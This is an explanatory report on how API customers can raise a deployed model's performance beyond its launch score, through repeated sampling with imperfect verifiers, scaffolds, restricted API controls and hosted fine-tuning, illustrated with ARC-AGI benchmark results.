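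Changes to the software around a model widen its enhancement gap, but moving users to a new model does not, because the new model has its own launch score. For example, two settings that OpenAI already used in ChatGPT raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games by 25 points, and no change to a prompt's wording could have replaced them. That gain is far larger than the few points that a better prompt adds on school mathematics, although the two tests are too different for an exact comparison.

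Developers can also make the product worse, for instance by lowering a message cap or switching users to a smaller model sooner. Chat users cannot keep the old version running or rebuild what was removed. They can still find and share better prompts, and a skilled user will get more from the same application than a beginner. But a developer that offers only chat access decides when the tools, context limits and reasoning settings change, and can test the new version before releasing it.

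## Repeated sampling and selection through an API

An API customer can write a short program that sends the same request two hundred times and stores the replies, a technique called repeated sampling. The customer then needs a way to pick one answer, and this selection step usually limits what repeated sampling can achieve.

### The chance that one attempt succeeds

Suppose a model solves a task with probability *p* on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. One attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*, and *k* attempts all fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

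pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If a model answers a question correctly in 2% of independent attempts, ten attempts by hand have an 18% chance (1 − 0.98^10) of producing at least one correct answer, and two hundred attempts by script have a 98% chance (1 − 0.98^200). A launch test that allowed one attempt would have measured a success rate of 2%.

Repeated sampling does not change the model, so it is a form of elicitation. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (Li and Liu, 2026) uses the term "accessible support" for the behaviors that a model can practically produce within a given budget. Some of these behaviors are so rare that they almost never appear in a single attempt, but they do appear when the model makes more attempts. Training on the successful attempts can then make these behaviors common. If *p*, the probability that a single attempt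 succeeds, is zero, more attempts do not help.

### Choosing with an imperfect verifier

A high pass@*k* means only that at least one of the *k* answers is probably right. Suppose a verifier accepts every right answer and 1% of wrong ones. Out of 10,000 answers from the model above, it accepts all 200 right answers and 98 of the 9,800 wrong ones. An accepted answer is then right 67% of the time (200 out of 298).

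Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives an exact formula for a user who submits one of the accepted answers at random:

chance of submitting a right answer = *P* × [1 − (1 − *s*)^*k*]

*s* is the chance that the verifier accepts any one attempt (0.0298 in the example), and *P* is the share of accepted answers that are correct (0.67). Only the part in brackets grows with *k*. After ten attempts, the chance of getting a correct answer is 17.5%, almost the same as with a perfect verifier. After two hundred it is 67%, and further attempts add almost nothing.

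The same verifier does much better with a stronger model. If the model is right half the time, 99% of the answers the verifier accepts are right, but if the model is right once in a thousand attempts, only 9% are. Selection is therefore least reliable on the tasks where the model most needs many attempts. *HALLMARK* (2026) reports a similar effect in tools that look for invented references in papers. When about 2% of references are invented, one in every 6 to 10 references that the best tools flag is actually invented. The most aggressive tools detect at least 87% of the invented references, but fewer than one in 35 of the references they flag is invented.

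Many verifiers make far more mistakes than the one in the example. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on verifier errors, cites a language model that accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. With *p* = 0.02, only about 5% of the answers it accepted would be right. The review also cites a specialised scoring model that accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of right ones. With the same *p*, 38% of the answers it accepted would be right, and extra attempts could make up for the right answers it rejected. The 2.0% figure comes from artificially corrupted answers, though, and a model's real mistakes may be harder to spot.

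A strict verifier can lower the success rate when there are few attempts to choose from. Iyengar analysed a coding agent's repairs to real software faults, filtered by a language model that estimated the probability that each repair was correct. With one attempt per fault, requiring a probability of at least 50% lowered the success rate from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the filter rejected some good repairs and there was no other attempt to use instead. Filtering became worthwhile once there were two attempts per fault, and a stricter filter once there were four.

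### Why real curves are flatter

The best-known early study, *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024), gave an open-weight model, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, up to 250 attempts at each software fault in SWE-bench Lite. The model solved 15.9% of the faults with one attempt and 56% with 250, while the best single-attempt system at the time solved 43%. On several kinds of task, the share of problems solved at least once kept rising with the number of attempts, often in proportion to the logarithm of that number.

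That is a large gain, but the formula for pass@*k* would have predicted almost 100%. The formula assumes that every task has the same *p*, whereas a real benchmark mixes tasks the model nearly always solves with tasks it almost never solves. The table shows the size of this effect in three columns, which all start from an average success rate of 2%.

| Attempts | Every task at 2%, perfect verifier | Every task at 2%, verifier passes 1% of wrong answers | One task in ten at 20%, the rest at zero, perfect verifier |
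|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 10 | 18.3% | 17.5% | 8.9% |
| 50 | 63.6% | 52.3% | 10.0% |
| 200 | 98.2% | 67.0% | 10.0% |

Iyengar found the same pattern in published samples from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model. On average, its attempts at problems from the MATH benchmark succeeded 27% of the time. If all the problems were equally hard, it would have solved 96% of them within ten attempts. It actually solved 61%, because it almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

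Adding a second model helps less than expected because models tend to fail on the same problems. Mixing attempts from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Google's Gemma-7B added 1.6 points on MATH, but would have added 5 if the models had failed independently. Verifiers also share errors. When eight language models judged answers to MATH-500, a third of the wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of them. Taking a majority of nine judgments instead of one therefore changed the final success rate by no more than 0.3 points. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, the judges' errors overlapped less, and nine judgments added 4.8 points when there were 64 answers to choose from.

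Majority voting, which picks the most common answer, needs no separate verifier. It works only if the right answer is more common than any single wrong one. On MATH, accuracy from voting over Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers levelled off near 43%, even though 98% of the problems had a right answer among thousands of samples. OpenAI likewise found that majority voting did not help its open-weight gpt-oss models on biology.

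Most of Iyengar's samples come from models released in 2024 or earlier, so these effects may be larger or smaller in current systems. McFadyen and colleagues' tests of newer models suggest that the gains have moved to harder tasks.

### Tasks with and without a cheap check

Formal proof checkers come closest to the perfect verifier. The model writes a proof in a computer-readable language, and a program checks that every step follows from the ones before. A wrong proof almost never passes, so success rises with pass@*k*. The user must still check that the formal statement expresses the intended claim.

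Code with tests is also easy to check, but the tests cover only some of the possible inputs. *Grading the Graders* (2026) makes the general point that checking selected cases can prove an answer wrong but not right. In an experiment on 20 problems checked this way, three wrong answers passed, each because the sample did not include the case that would have exposed the error. Checking more cases makes wrong answers less likely to pass.

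Wrong programs from better models are also harder to catch. On HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, Iyengar compared the original tests with a more thorough set. The original tests passed 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, a weak early model, and 31% of those by GPT-4o. A user who moves to a stronger model therefore cannot assume that the old verifier is still good enough. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024), which first reported this pattern, also warns that using the same tests to choose a program and to grade it hides the verifier's mistakes and makes the reported score too high.

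Laboratory advice has no comparable check. An API can supply two hundred versions of a cloning protocol overnight, but testing one takes days of work and uses up materials. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, models often recommended the wrong materials, and beginners had no quick way to notice. A second model can judge whether a protocol looks plausible, but it may have learned the same mistake. Strategic advice is even harder to check. A company can enter a market only once under a given set of conditions, and the outcome is weak evidence of whether the advice was good.

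Theoretical research lies between these cases. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) describes using one AI system to look for flaws in economic arguments written with the help of another. The checker raises false alarms, which a person has to sort out, but a flawed step that both systems accept is more dangerous because it passes unnoticed. Without an independent check, extra attempts mostly produce more material for a person to judge, so that person's time limits how much repeated sampling can help.

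### Land's ARC-AGI-2 system

A program can only partly check solutions to ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid, with two guesses allowed. The program can test a proposed rule against the examples, but many rules fit the examples and still fail on the new grid.

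Land (2026), in *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2*, describes a system that he built alone, with AI assistance, on the APIs of three companies. It works in three steps:

1. It generates up to 29 candidate answers with GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5. Eight come from a text version of the puzzle, ten from a picture, and eleven from asking the model to write a program. If the first eight largely agree, the system skips the rest.
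2. It puts all the candidates and their explanations into one long prompt and sends it to GPT-5.2 three times, each time asking for the two most likely answers.
3. It gives two points to each first choice and one to each second choice, and submits the two answers with the most points.

In results announced on 3 February 2026, the system scored 72.9% on ARC Prize's semi-private puzzles, at $38.99 a puzzle. On their own, GPT-5.2 scored 52.9% at its highest reasoning setting, for $1.90 a puzzle, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 37.6%, for $2.40, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 31%. The 54.0% that Land lists for Gemini 3 Pro is the score of Poetiq's method, not of the model alone. The system scored 20 points higher than its best component, at about 20 times the cost.

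In Land's own run on the public puzzles, which scored 76.1%, at least one candidate was right for 144 of the 167 test grids (86%), and the system solved 128 (77%). The judges passed over a right answer on 17 grids. Choosing the most common answers instead would have solved about 120, so most of the system's score did not depend on the judges. They did recover seven answers that voting would have lost, including one on a grid where twelve candidates agreed on one wrong answer, eight agreed on another, and only one was right. Judging made up 13% of the cost.

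Land tried to make the candidates' errors less alike, and using different versions of each puzzle helped. Of the 130 grids that received all 29 candidates, six were answered correctly only by candidates using pictures, and seven only by those using programs. Detailed instructions on how to reason made the errors more alike by pushing candidates towards the same answer.

The evidence is limited because each headline score comes from one run, and Land could not afford to rerun the system with parts removed, at about $2,400 per run. He had tuned the system on the public puzzles, but the semi-private ones were new to it. He also notes that models released after he submitted the system in December 2025 had narrowed its lead at a fraction of the cost.

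### What the API exposes

Land's method needs little from an API beyond a large number of calls. Other ways of generating and choosing answers depend on controls that the developer may or may not offer:

- Temperature sets how random the model's choice of each token is. A higher value makes repeated answers more varied.
- Token probabilities show how likely the model rated each token it produced, which a program can use as a rough measure of confidence.
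- A prefilled reply is an opening that the user writes and the model continues.
- Visible reasoning lets a person or program inspect the steps behind an answer.
- Rate limits cap how much a customer can send in a given time.
- The price determines how many attempts a budget covers.

By late 2026 the main developers had withdrawn several of these controls from their newer models. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, customers must remove temperature settings and requests for token probabilities whenever a model reasons before answering. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol always reason, so neither control is available on them. Users can still switch reasoning off in three other models in the family.

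Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells customers to leave out temperature, and a prefilled reply produces an error. In August 2025, Anthropic had only stopped Claude Opus 4.1 users from combining temperature with top-p, a related setting. Google's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* documentation states that the model ignores custom temperatures and rejects prefilled replies. Google's latest general-use Gemini models also no longer offer the setting that returned several answers to one request. The table shows what outsiders lose, with the last column inferred from how each technique works.

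| Control | Availability in late 2026 | What its absence blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | Withheld on GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 3.6 Flash | Tuning how much repeated answers vary |
| Token probabilities | Withheld on GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | Ranking answers by the model's own confidence |
| Prefilled replies | Withheld on Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 3.6 Flash | Restarting many attempts from the exact middle of a promising answer |
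| Visible reasoning | Encrypted by Anthropic | Verifiers that check each step; training another model on the reasoning |

Losing control of temperature matters least, because answers still vary at the default setting. Land ran several of his generators repeatedly with identical prompts and settings, and varied the answers further by changing how he presented the puzzle. The other losses affect selection more. A user without token probabilities can ask the same question many times and count how often the answers agree, but this costs more. If the reasoning is hidden, the user can ask for a written explanation, as Land did, though it may not match the steps the model took.

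According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, the company restricts access to Claude's reasoning to prevent others from distilling it without permission. Customers receive the reasoning encrypted and send it back with the next request so that the model can continue from it. On Claude Fable 5.2, the request fails if the customer has changed an earlier part of the conversation. Anthropic acknowledges that these edits have legitimate uses, such as shortening a long record. Customers can choose to drop the reasoning, and the model then continues without it. Losing earlier reasoning lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's launch score on ARC-AGI-3.

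Rate limits and prices slow repeated sampling but don't block it. In Land's public run, 84% of the calls to GPT-5.2 failed because of rate limits, timeouts and server errors, so his program had to keep retrying. For the semi-private test, ARC Prize used a mode in which OpenAI stores no data. That mode disabled tools, so the model could not run and correct its programs as it wrote them.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists prices of $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. If each attempt reads 2,000 tokens and writes 20,000, ten attempts cost about $10 and two hundred cost about $204. Two hundred attempts would cost about $163 on Claude Fable 5.2, which is priced at $8 and $40. The older Claude Fable 5.1 has the same list price as Astra, but Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* page offers half price for batch requests, so two hundred attempts would cost about $102. These sums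 are small for one valuable problem, but two hundred attempts at each of 500 problems would cost about $102,000 on Astra.

The results a user gets from a given budget also depend on how they divide it between attempts, models and checking. Iyengar's planning method, which first measures the models and the verifier on a sample of solved tasks, came within 0.8 points of the best possible division in each of his main tests. Every fixed rule he tried, such as always using the strongest model, lost at least 2.5 points in some setting. In a simulation on programming problems, stopping at the first accepted answer saved 5% to 25% of the budget with almost no loss of accuracy.

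## Scaffolds and tools built on an API

A scaffold can use the result of a failed attempt in the next one, whereas repeated sampling starts every attempt from the same request. If the model writes a program that crashes, for example, the scaffold puts the error message into the next call. This normally requires API access, because software has to make the calls and act on the replies.

### The parts of a scaffold

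A language model only produces text. When it writes a request to run a program, other software has to recognise the request, run the program and return the output. Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, a survey of agent design, divide that software into six parts:

- Observation turns a screen, an error log or a game board into something the model can read.
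- Context management chooses what goes into each call, such as instructions, tool descriptions and parts of the history.
- Tools carry out what the model asks for, such as editing a file or searching the web.
- Memory stores the history, plans and files outside the model.
- The control loop determines when to call the model again, when to retry and when to stop.
- Checks test the results, block forbidden actions and repair or undo mistakes.

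An agent's memory can be a simple record of its steps. *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (2026) describes Ark, a research prototype that stores the tool used at each step, its input and its output. Ark discards this record when the program ends, so it starts every task with an empty memory. Saving the record to disk would let it resume interrupted work and reuse earlier findings.

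*HarnessX* (2026), by the Darwin Agent Team, describes a toolkit for building scaffolds. A programmer can insert code at eight points: the start and end of the task, the start and end of each step, and before and after each model call and tool call. Code inserted before a tool call can change the tool's input or withhold approval, and code inserted after a model call can correct a badly formatted reply. All eight points are outside the model, so an API customer can use them all without the weights.

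### One game, step by step

Fox, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PRO-LONG*, describe a scaffold for long tasks that is simple enough to follow from start to finish. They tested it on the ARC-AGI-3 games. One of these, called tu93, is a maze in which the player must reach a goal tile while disarming turrets, though the model has to discover this for itself. A turn works as follows:

1. The scaffold writes out the board as 64 rows of 64 characters, one for each coloured cell, and sends it to the model with about 30 lines of general instructions.
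2. The model reasons about the board. It can also read and write files, search text and run Python programs.
3. The model returns a list of up to 20 moves.
4. The game carries out the moves. After each one, the scaffold adds an entry to a log file with the move, the resulting board, the level, the score and the model's summary of its plan.
5. The scaffold calls the model again with the new board, until the game ends or the model has used its 500 moves.

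The log soon becomes too long for the model to read at once. Five hundred boards contain about two million characters, and OpenAI notes that its models use roughly one token for each character of a board. The agents in this experiment could process about 250,000 tokens at a time, so the model searches the log with code, for instance to find every move that changed the score.

*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that ARC Prize, the foundation behind the benchmark, also ran GPT-6 Astra in this scaffold. In the game tu93, Astra first wrote a program that found routes through the maze. It then added rules for combat in a second program and the movements of patrols in a third. A fourth program compared its predictions with what had happened in the game.

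That last program is a form of error recovery. In another game, Claude Fable 5 wrote a script that replayed every logged move through its own simulation and compared the predicted boards with the recorded ones. It used the mismatches to revise a rule it had inferred wrongly. Without the complete log, the model would have had much less evidence to test the rule.

Scaffolds also have to recover from more ordinary failures. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* presents code for an open-source scaffold based on PRO-LONG. The scaffold can retry failed requests to the model. If the model finishes without writing its list of moves, the scaffold sends a reminder that specifies the file and format. It then checks the list before playing any moves.

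The software can be simple. Fox and colleagues ran GPT and Claude models in Codex and Claude Code, their developers' own coding agents. For Kimi K3, an open-weight model, they used a public scaffold of around 200 lines whose only tool is a command line.

### Gains with the model held fixed

The clearest way to test a scaffold is to remove one part of the software and keep the model the same. Fox and colleagues compared PRO-LONG with the same coding agent without the log. This simpler agent could still run code and write its own notes. Adding the log raised scores on the public games by an average of 18.0 percentage points across GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Fable 5, with gains ranging from 15.7 to 21.0 points. More powerful ways of searching the log increased the gain, while extra tools for taking notes added little.

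An 18-point rise does not necessarily mean that the model solved 18% more levels, because the benchmark also rewards efficiency. If a person needs *h* moves for a level and the agent needs *a*, the agent's score for that level is

*S* = the smaller of (*h*/*a*)² and 1.15

An agent that takes twice as many moves as the human baseline gets a quarter of the credit for a level. Each level is weighted by its number, so the third counts three times as much as the first. In a six-level game, an agent that completes only the first three levels at human speed scores 29%, while one that completes all six with twice the human number of moves scores 25%. A scaffold can therefore raise the score by helping the agent solve more levels or use fewer moves.

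More elaborate software did not reliably do better. With GPT-5.5, Rodionov's agent, which uses about 600 lines of instructions, scored 45.1%, while PRO-LONG scored 41.2% using 5.8 times fewer tokens. With Claude Opus 4.6, PRO-LONG scored 42.4%, about three points more than the best specialised scaffold for that model. Fox and colleagues report 97.4% for Claude Fable 5, but they took the better of two runs and allowed more moves.

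Comparisons with official scores are harder to interpret. Strands Agents, which is promoting its own software, compares its 99.95% score for Claude Opus 5 with the model's official 30.16%. The company tested 25 games, apparently the public ones, while the official score comes from a semi-private set. It isn't clear which set is harder. ARC Prize now states in its testing policy that the public games are harder, but GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher on them (13.3%) than in its official result (7.8%).

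Gains also appear outside games. HarnessX includes a system that improves scaffolds automatically. The system summarises records of earlier runs, plans a change, then writes and reviews the new code, which a fixed test accepts or rejects. The Darwin Agent Team tested the system with three models on five benchmarks, including household tasks, online shopping and software repair. Scores rose in 14 of the 15 model-benchmark pairs, and the average gain across all 15 was 14.5 percentage points.

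The weakest model usually gained the most. On the household tasks, Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, gained 44.0 points, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained 11.2. Most of the changes were to tools and to the information included in each call. Training the model alongside its scaffold added another 4.7 points on average, but this requires more than ordinary API access.

Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI4AI at Test-Time*, had AI models, called builders, write scaffolds to help GPT-5.4-mini answer questions about what characters in a story believe, want or intend. Each builder received 195 questions with answers to work with. Qian and colleagues then tested the finished scaffold on the full set of 3,900.

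GPT-5.4-mini answered 48.8% correctly without a scaffold, averaged over four benchmarks. With scaffolds built by AI models, it averaged 76.3% across 57 runs, a gain of 27.5 points. The best run reached 91.2%, below the 93.9% that GPT-5.4-mini reached with a scaffold designed by people. All 11 builder configurations improved on the original score. GPT-5.4-mini was itself one of the builders and raised its own average to 68.1%, so some of the gain did not require a stronger model.

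Much of the improvement came from ordinary programming. Every scaffold enforced an answer format, and 54 of the 57 used different procedures for different kinds of question. About half included code that worked out some answers by fixed rules. On one benchmark, the wording of the questions was regular enough for such rules to produce perfect scores. The complete system did answer those questions, but users whose questions vary more in wording should expect a smaller gain.

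Of the 57 scaffolds, 56 also set the temperature to zero to make the answers less variable. OpenAI no longer offers that control on GPT-6 Astra. An API customer's options therefore depend partly on which controls the developer makes available, even when the scaffold runs on the customer's computer.

Adding a scaffold can also raise scores more than using a larger model. GPT-5.4 scored 61.9% without a scaffold, well below the average for the smaller GPT-5.4 model with one. However, this comparison favours the smaller model, because users can add a scaffold to the larger one too. In a separate comparison with five builders, scaffolds raised GPT-5.4-mini's score from 48.8% to 75.0%. Gemini 3.5 Flash, a stronger model, gained less but still scored higher, rising from 76.1% to 87.1%.

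Scaffolds can also lower scores. On two benchmarks where Gemini 3.5 Flash already did well, its accuracy fell from 82% to 77% and from 98% to 96%. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports a much larger failure. In a test with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% with software written by hand for one known game, but it scored 0% on an unfamiliar game. PRO-LONG avoids this problem by providing a general way to store and search past moves, without a strategy for any particular game.

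### Reliability and new abilities

A scaffold might help a model succeed more often at tasks it already solves occasionally, or solve tasks it couldn't solve before. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Elicitation or Expansion?*, call the first effect elicitation and the second expansion. They distinguish the two by giving the original and improved scaffolds many attempts at the same tasks. If the original catches up with more attempts, the improvement was mostly in reliability.

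Kim and colleagues used an agent based on Claude Opus 5 to rewrite basic scaffolds for smaller models. On LawBench, where the task is to predict charges in criminal cases, the new scaffold raised GPT-OSS-20B's single-attempt accuracy by 25 points. When the model had 64 attempts at each of 100 cases, it solved 53 at least once with the original scaffold and 56 with the new one. The new scaffold led it to solve seven cases it had missed with the original, but it also missed four it had previously solved.

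The better scaffold would therefore add only three points for a customer who could pay for 64 attempts and recognise every right answer, compared with 25 points for a customer who could try only once. Scaffolding and repeated sampling partly substitute for each other, so adding their separately measured gains would overstate what an API customer can achieve.

The result was different when the scaffold could fetch new information. HotpotQA contains questions that require facts from more than one article, and one of them asked about the producer of the film *Blow Out*. The original scaffold repeated the question as its second search and never found the article on the producer, George Litto, in 128 runs. The improved scaffold searched for a name it had just found, reached the article in 125 runs and answered correctly in 122. More attempts with the original scaffold would probably not have helped,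 because it kept searching for the wrong thing.

Average gains can still hide poor results on hard tasks. On the hard HotpotQA questions, improved scaffolds made Qwen3-8B more accurate on the first attempt but barely increased the number of questions it solved within 128 attempts. The reported percentages correspond to 29 of 41 questions solved with the original scaffold and 29 or 30 with the improved ones. The larger Qwen3-32B solved 32 with the original scaffold. Optimising the scaffold specifically for hard questions raised first-attempt accuracy again, but the number solved within 128 attempts stayed at 30.

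These differences amount to one to three questions, so they are weak evidence of a general limit. They also mostly compare a small model in a better scaffold with a larger model. But in one version with looser limits on each attempt, the improved scaffold fell below the small model's own original result on hard questions. On AppWorld, where agents operate simulated applications, the improved scaffolds did better. Their percentages correspond to 56 to 58 of 63 hard tasks solved at least once, compared with 52 for the original scaffold. The model also solved 58 in the original scaffold when given more time to reason.

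Some apparent gains have little to do with reasoning. Exact-match scoring on HotpotQA rejected "Marcy Playground was formed first" because the expected answer was only the band's name. Under that rule, Qwen3-32B scored below Qwen3-8B. Kim and colleagues switched to a more flexible scorer, but on a benchmark with exact-match scoring, an outsider could get a large gain from a few lines of code that shorten the answers. That gain is still useful to a customer whose other software needs answers in the exact format.

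Improvements also failed to transfer between similar tasks. Kim and colleagues tested the scaffold developed partly with LawBench on three new classification datasets. Its success rate within 64 attempts was 6 to 11 percentage points lower than the basic scaffold's. Under one of its rules, the scaffold used a prompt that allowed several labels, which suits criminal cases with several charges. It used the same prompt for bank customers' questions, each of which needed exactly one label.

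These experiments used fairly small open-weight models, so they don't settle how much new ability a scaffold can give the strongest models. They do suggest that a scaffold's effect depends on whether it gives the model new information. In the classification tasks, the model worked from a fixed set of text and examples, so better software mainly helped it use what it already had. In HotpotQA and AppWorld, a better search or action could produce evidence the model would not otherwise have seen.

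### Computing more than a single pass

A scaffold might add ability even without new information, by combining many small steps. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (Gai, Block and Risteski, 2026) proves a result of this kind. Its example task is to determine whether any route on a map of one-way streets leads from place *s* to place *t*.

Suppose the model can only answer whether a street runs directly from one given place to another. The scaffold keeps a list of places it has reached and a queue of places whose exits it has not checked. Both start with *s*. It takes a place from the queue, asks the model about each other place in turn whether a street runs directly there, and adds any new places it finds to the list and the queue. When the queue is empty, the list contains every place reachable from *s*. For a map with *n* places, this takes at most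 about *n*² questions.

Each question requires only a lookup on the map, but solving the whole problem at once is much harder for a model. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, has a fixed number of layers. Under standard assumptions about its size and numerical precision, it can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰, which covers calculations with a fixed number of parallel stages. Finding a route is one of the hardest problems in another class, NL. Most experts believe that some NL problems are outside TC⁰. If they are right, no such transformer can solve the route problem for every map in a single pass.

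The proof also covers models that write a short chain of reasoning, whose length grows only with the logarithm of the map's size. It does not rule out success with much longer reasoning, in which a model could keep its own list of places and carry out the search itself. In an arithmetic experiment by Gai and colleagues, a model trained to write longer reasoning matched and eventually outperformed a short-reasoning model with a scaffold. Current models such as GPT-6 Astra often reason at length, so the theorem does not establish that scaffolds give them abilities they otherwise lack.

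Gai and colleagues also tested whether training could build a scaffold's benefit into a model. They put Qwen3-1.7B in a scaffold that generated several solutions to each competition mathematics problem and combined them in stages. The scaffolded model reached 43.6% accuracy with 85 model calls per problem. They then trained the same model on records of these runs so that it could attempt the whole procedure in one response. Its accuracy levelled off near 36%. Training more of its parameters added only 2.2 points, but using a 4-billion-parameter model closed the gap.

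The trained model had to match the work of 85 calls in one response, so part of the difference reflects the amount of computation. Developers who want to build outsiders' techniques into their next release may therefore need a larger model or longer reasoning to reproduce what the scaffold does. Until they provide either, API customers with the scaffold keep an advantage over people who use the model directly.

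The theorem and the experiments by Kim and colleagues are compatible. The theorem shows that a combination of simple steps can solve problems that a limited single pass cannot. The experiments measure how often this happens with particular scaffolds on particular benchmarks, where much of the gain was in reliability. New abilities and better reliability both count towards the enhancement gap. But if a scaffold only improves reliability, many attempts with the original model would already reveal most of the tasks the scaffolded model could solve, whereas new abilities would be harder to anticipate in this way.

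### The two GPT-6 Astra scores

On the day OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, ARC Prize published results from running two scaffolds on the semi-private ARC-AGI-3 games. The Standard scaffold gives models from every company the same minimal interface and lets each model choose which notes to carry forward. The Provider Adapter keeps the model's hidden reasoning between requests and summarises older material, as OpenAI's two settings for GPT-5.6 Sol do. The table gives the score and cost at each level of reasoning effort.

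| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard scaffold | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost in thousands of dollars, Standard scaffold | Cost in thousands of dollars, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 26.1 | 17.3 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 37.3 | 18.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 40.7 | 18.8 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 48.1 | 19.3 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 38.2 | 21.3 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 49.8 | 23.5 |

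The best score was 62.7% with the Standard scaffold and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. Reasoning effort greatly affected scores with the Standard scaffold but made very little difference with the Adapter, probably because the Standard scaffold does not preserve earlier reasoning. This had also held back GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra could retain information only in its notes, for which it invented a compact shorthand. In one game, it wrote "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" to record the next changes to two coloured mechanisms.

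Where both scaffolds solved the same game at the same effort, runs with the Adapter also used 49% fewer tokens and took less than a third of the time. At maximum effort with the Adapter, Astra needed fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

ARC Prize's policy is to report a single run without averaging, so small differences between rows may be due to chance. The 99.9% is the highest of six Adapter scores, but the lowest is 96.7%, so choosing the best row makes little difference. The lowest score is from a setting labelled "none", which is puzzling because OpenAI's guide to GPT-6 describes Astra as a model that always reasons. Customers may not be able to select that setting.

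Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. As The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out, Sol's score came from the Standard scaffold, so the fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7% on that scaffold. The model had still improved enormously, but the gap between 7.8% and 99.9% also includes the effect of the Adapter. On the public games, the same two kinds of feature had raised Sol's score to only 38.3%, so they don't guarantee a near-perfect score.

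ARC Prize says the provider designed the Adapter's two features but doesn't specify who can use them. Other evidence indicates that API customers can. In July, OpenAI recommended both features to developers who use its Responses API, the newer of its two main interfaces for sending requests to a model. A program can keep GPT-5.6's reasoning just by including the previous response's identifier in its request. The Next Web says the Adapter for Astra uses documented features that any developer can call.

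Outsiders can also run the test software. ARC Prize publishes the code, and its *Benchmarking Agent* explains how to use it with one's own API keys. Outsiders cannot run it on the semi-private games, so they can repeat the method but not the exact test. Cost may also be an obstacle, since every run in the table cost more than $17,000, above the $10,000 limit in ARC Prize's own testing policy.

Astra's enhancement gap on the first day is about 37 points if we take 62.7% as its launch score, but almost zero if we take 99.9%. Outsiders could close the 37-point gap with features OpenAI already offered.

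API customers can write their own software to summarise an old conversation, although the result may be worse than OpenAI's version. They can preserve hidden reasoning only through OpenAI's service, because they never see it. PRO-LONG offers a partial substitute by recording the boards, moves and stated plans, which customers can see. If OpenAI withdrew the feature that preserves reasoning, customers could still keep such a log, but they could not recover the hidden reasoning that led to each move.

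## What fine-tuning APIs add and what they hold back

A scaffold must resend its instructions and examples with every call because the model doesn't change. A fine-tuning API lets a customer train some of that guidance into a copy of the model that the developer or a cloud company hosts.

### A hosted job from start to finish

Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning* describes the process on Foundry, a Microsoft platform that hosts OpenAI's models among others. In a supervised job, the model learns from examples of good answers:

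1. The customer prepares a file of example conversations, each with instructions, a request and the reply the model should learn to give.
2. The customer uploads the file, and Microsoft's software checks its format and size. A job needs at least 10 examples, but Microsoft recommends hundreds or thousands.
3. The customer chooses a base model and can adjust a few settings, such as the number of times training goes through the examples.
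4. Microsoft trains the copy, which takes minutes to hours, and saves a version after each pass. If the copy keeps improving on the training examples but gets worse on a separate set, it is probably memorising them.
5. The customer deploys the finished copy at a private endpoint, an address that the customer's own programs can call like any other hosted model.

Microsoft also runs safety evaluations. If a customer pauses a job on an OpenAI model, the partly trained version becomes available only after those evaluations finish.

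The training in step 4 usually changes a small add-on, not the full set of weights. Microsoft uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves each large table of weights *W* as it is and learns a correction from two much narrower tables, *B* and *A*:

*W′* = *W* + *BA*

Suppose *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, which is about 16.8 million numbers. If *B* has 16 columns and *A* has 16 rows, training adjusts only 131,072 numbers, less than 1% as many. The provider can then run one shared model and apply each customer's correction when a request arrives. Training a full copy allows larger changes, but the provider would have to store and run a separate model for each customer.

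Google also trains add-ons, which it calls adapters. According to Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning*, users can choose the adapter's size. A larger adapter can learn more complex tasks but needs more examples and longer training.

### Learning from examples or from a grader

Supervised fine-tuning requires good answers for the model to copy. Reinforcement fine-tuning requires only prompts and a grader that scores each answer. Google Cloud's *About reinforcement learning fine-tuning for Gemini models* describes the process as a loop. The model writes several answers to a prompt, the grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The updated model then writes new answers, and the loop repeats. The grader can be ordinary code, such as a program that runs tests, or another language model.

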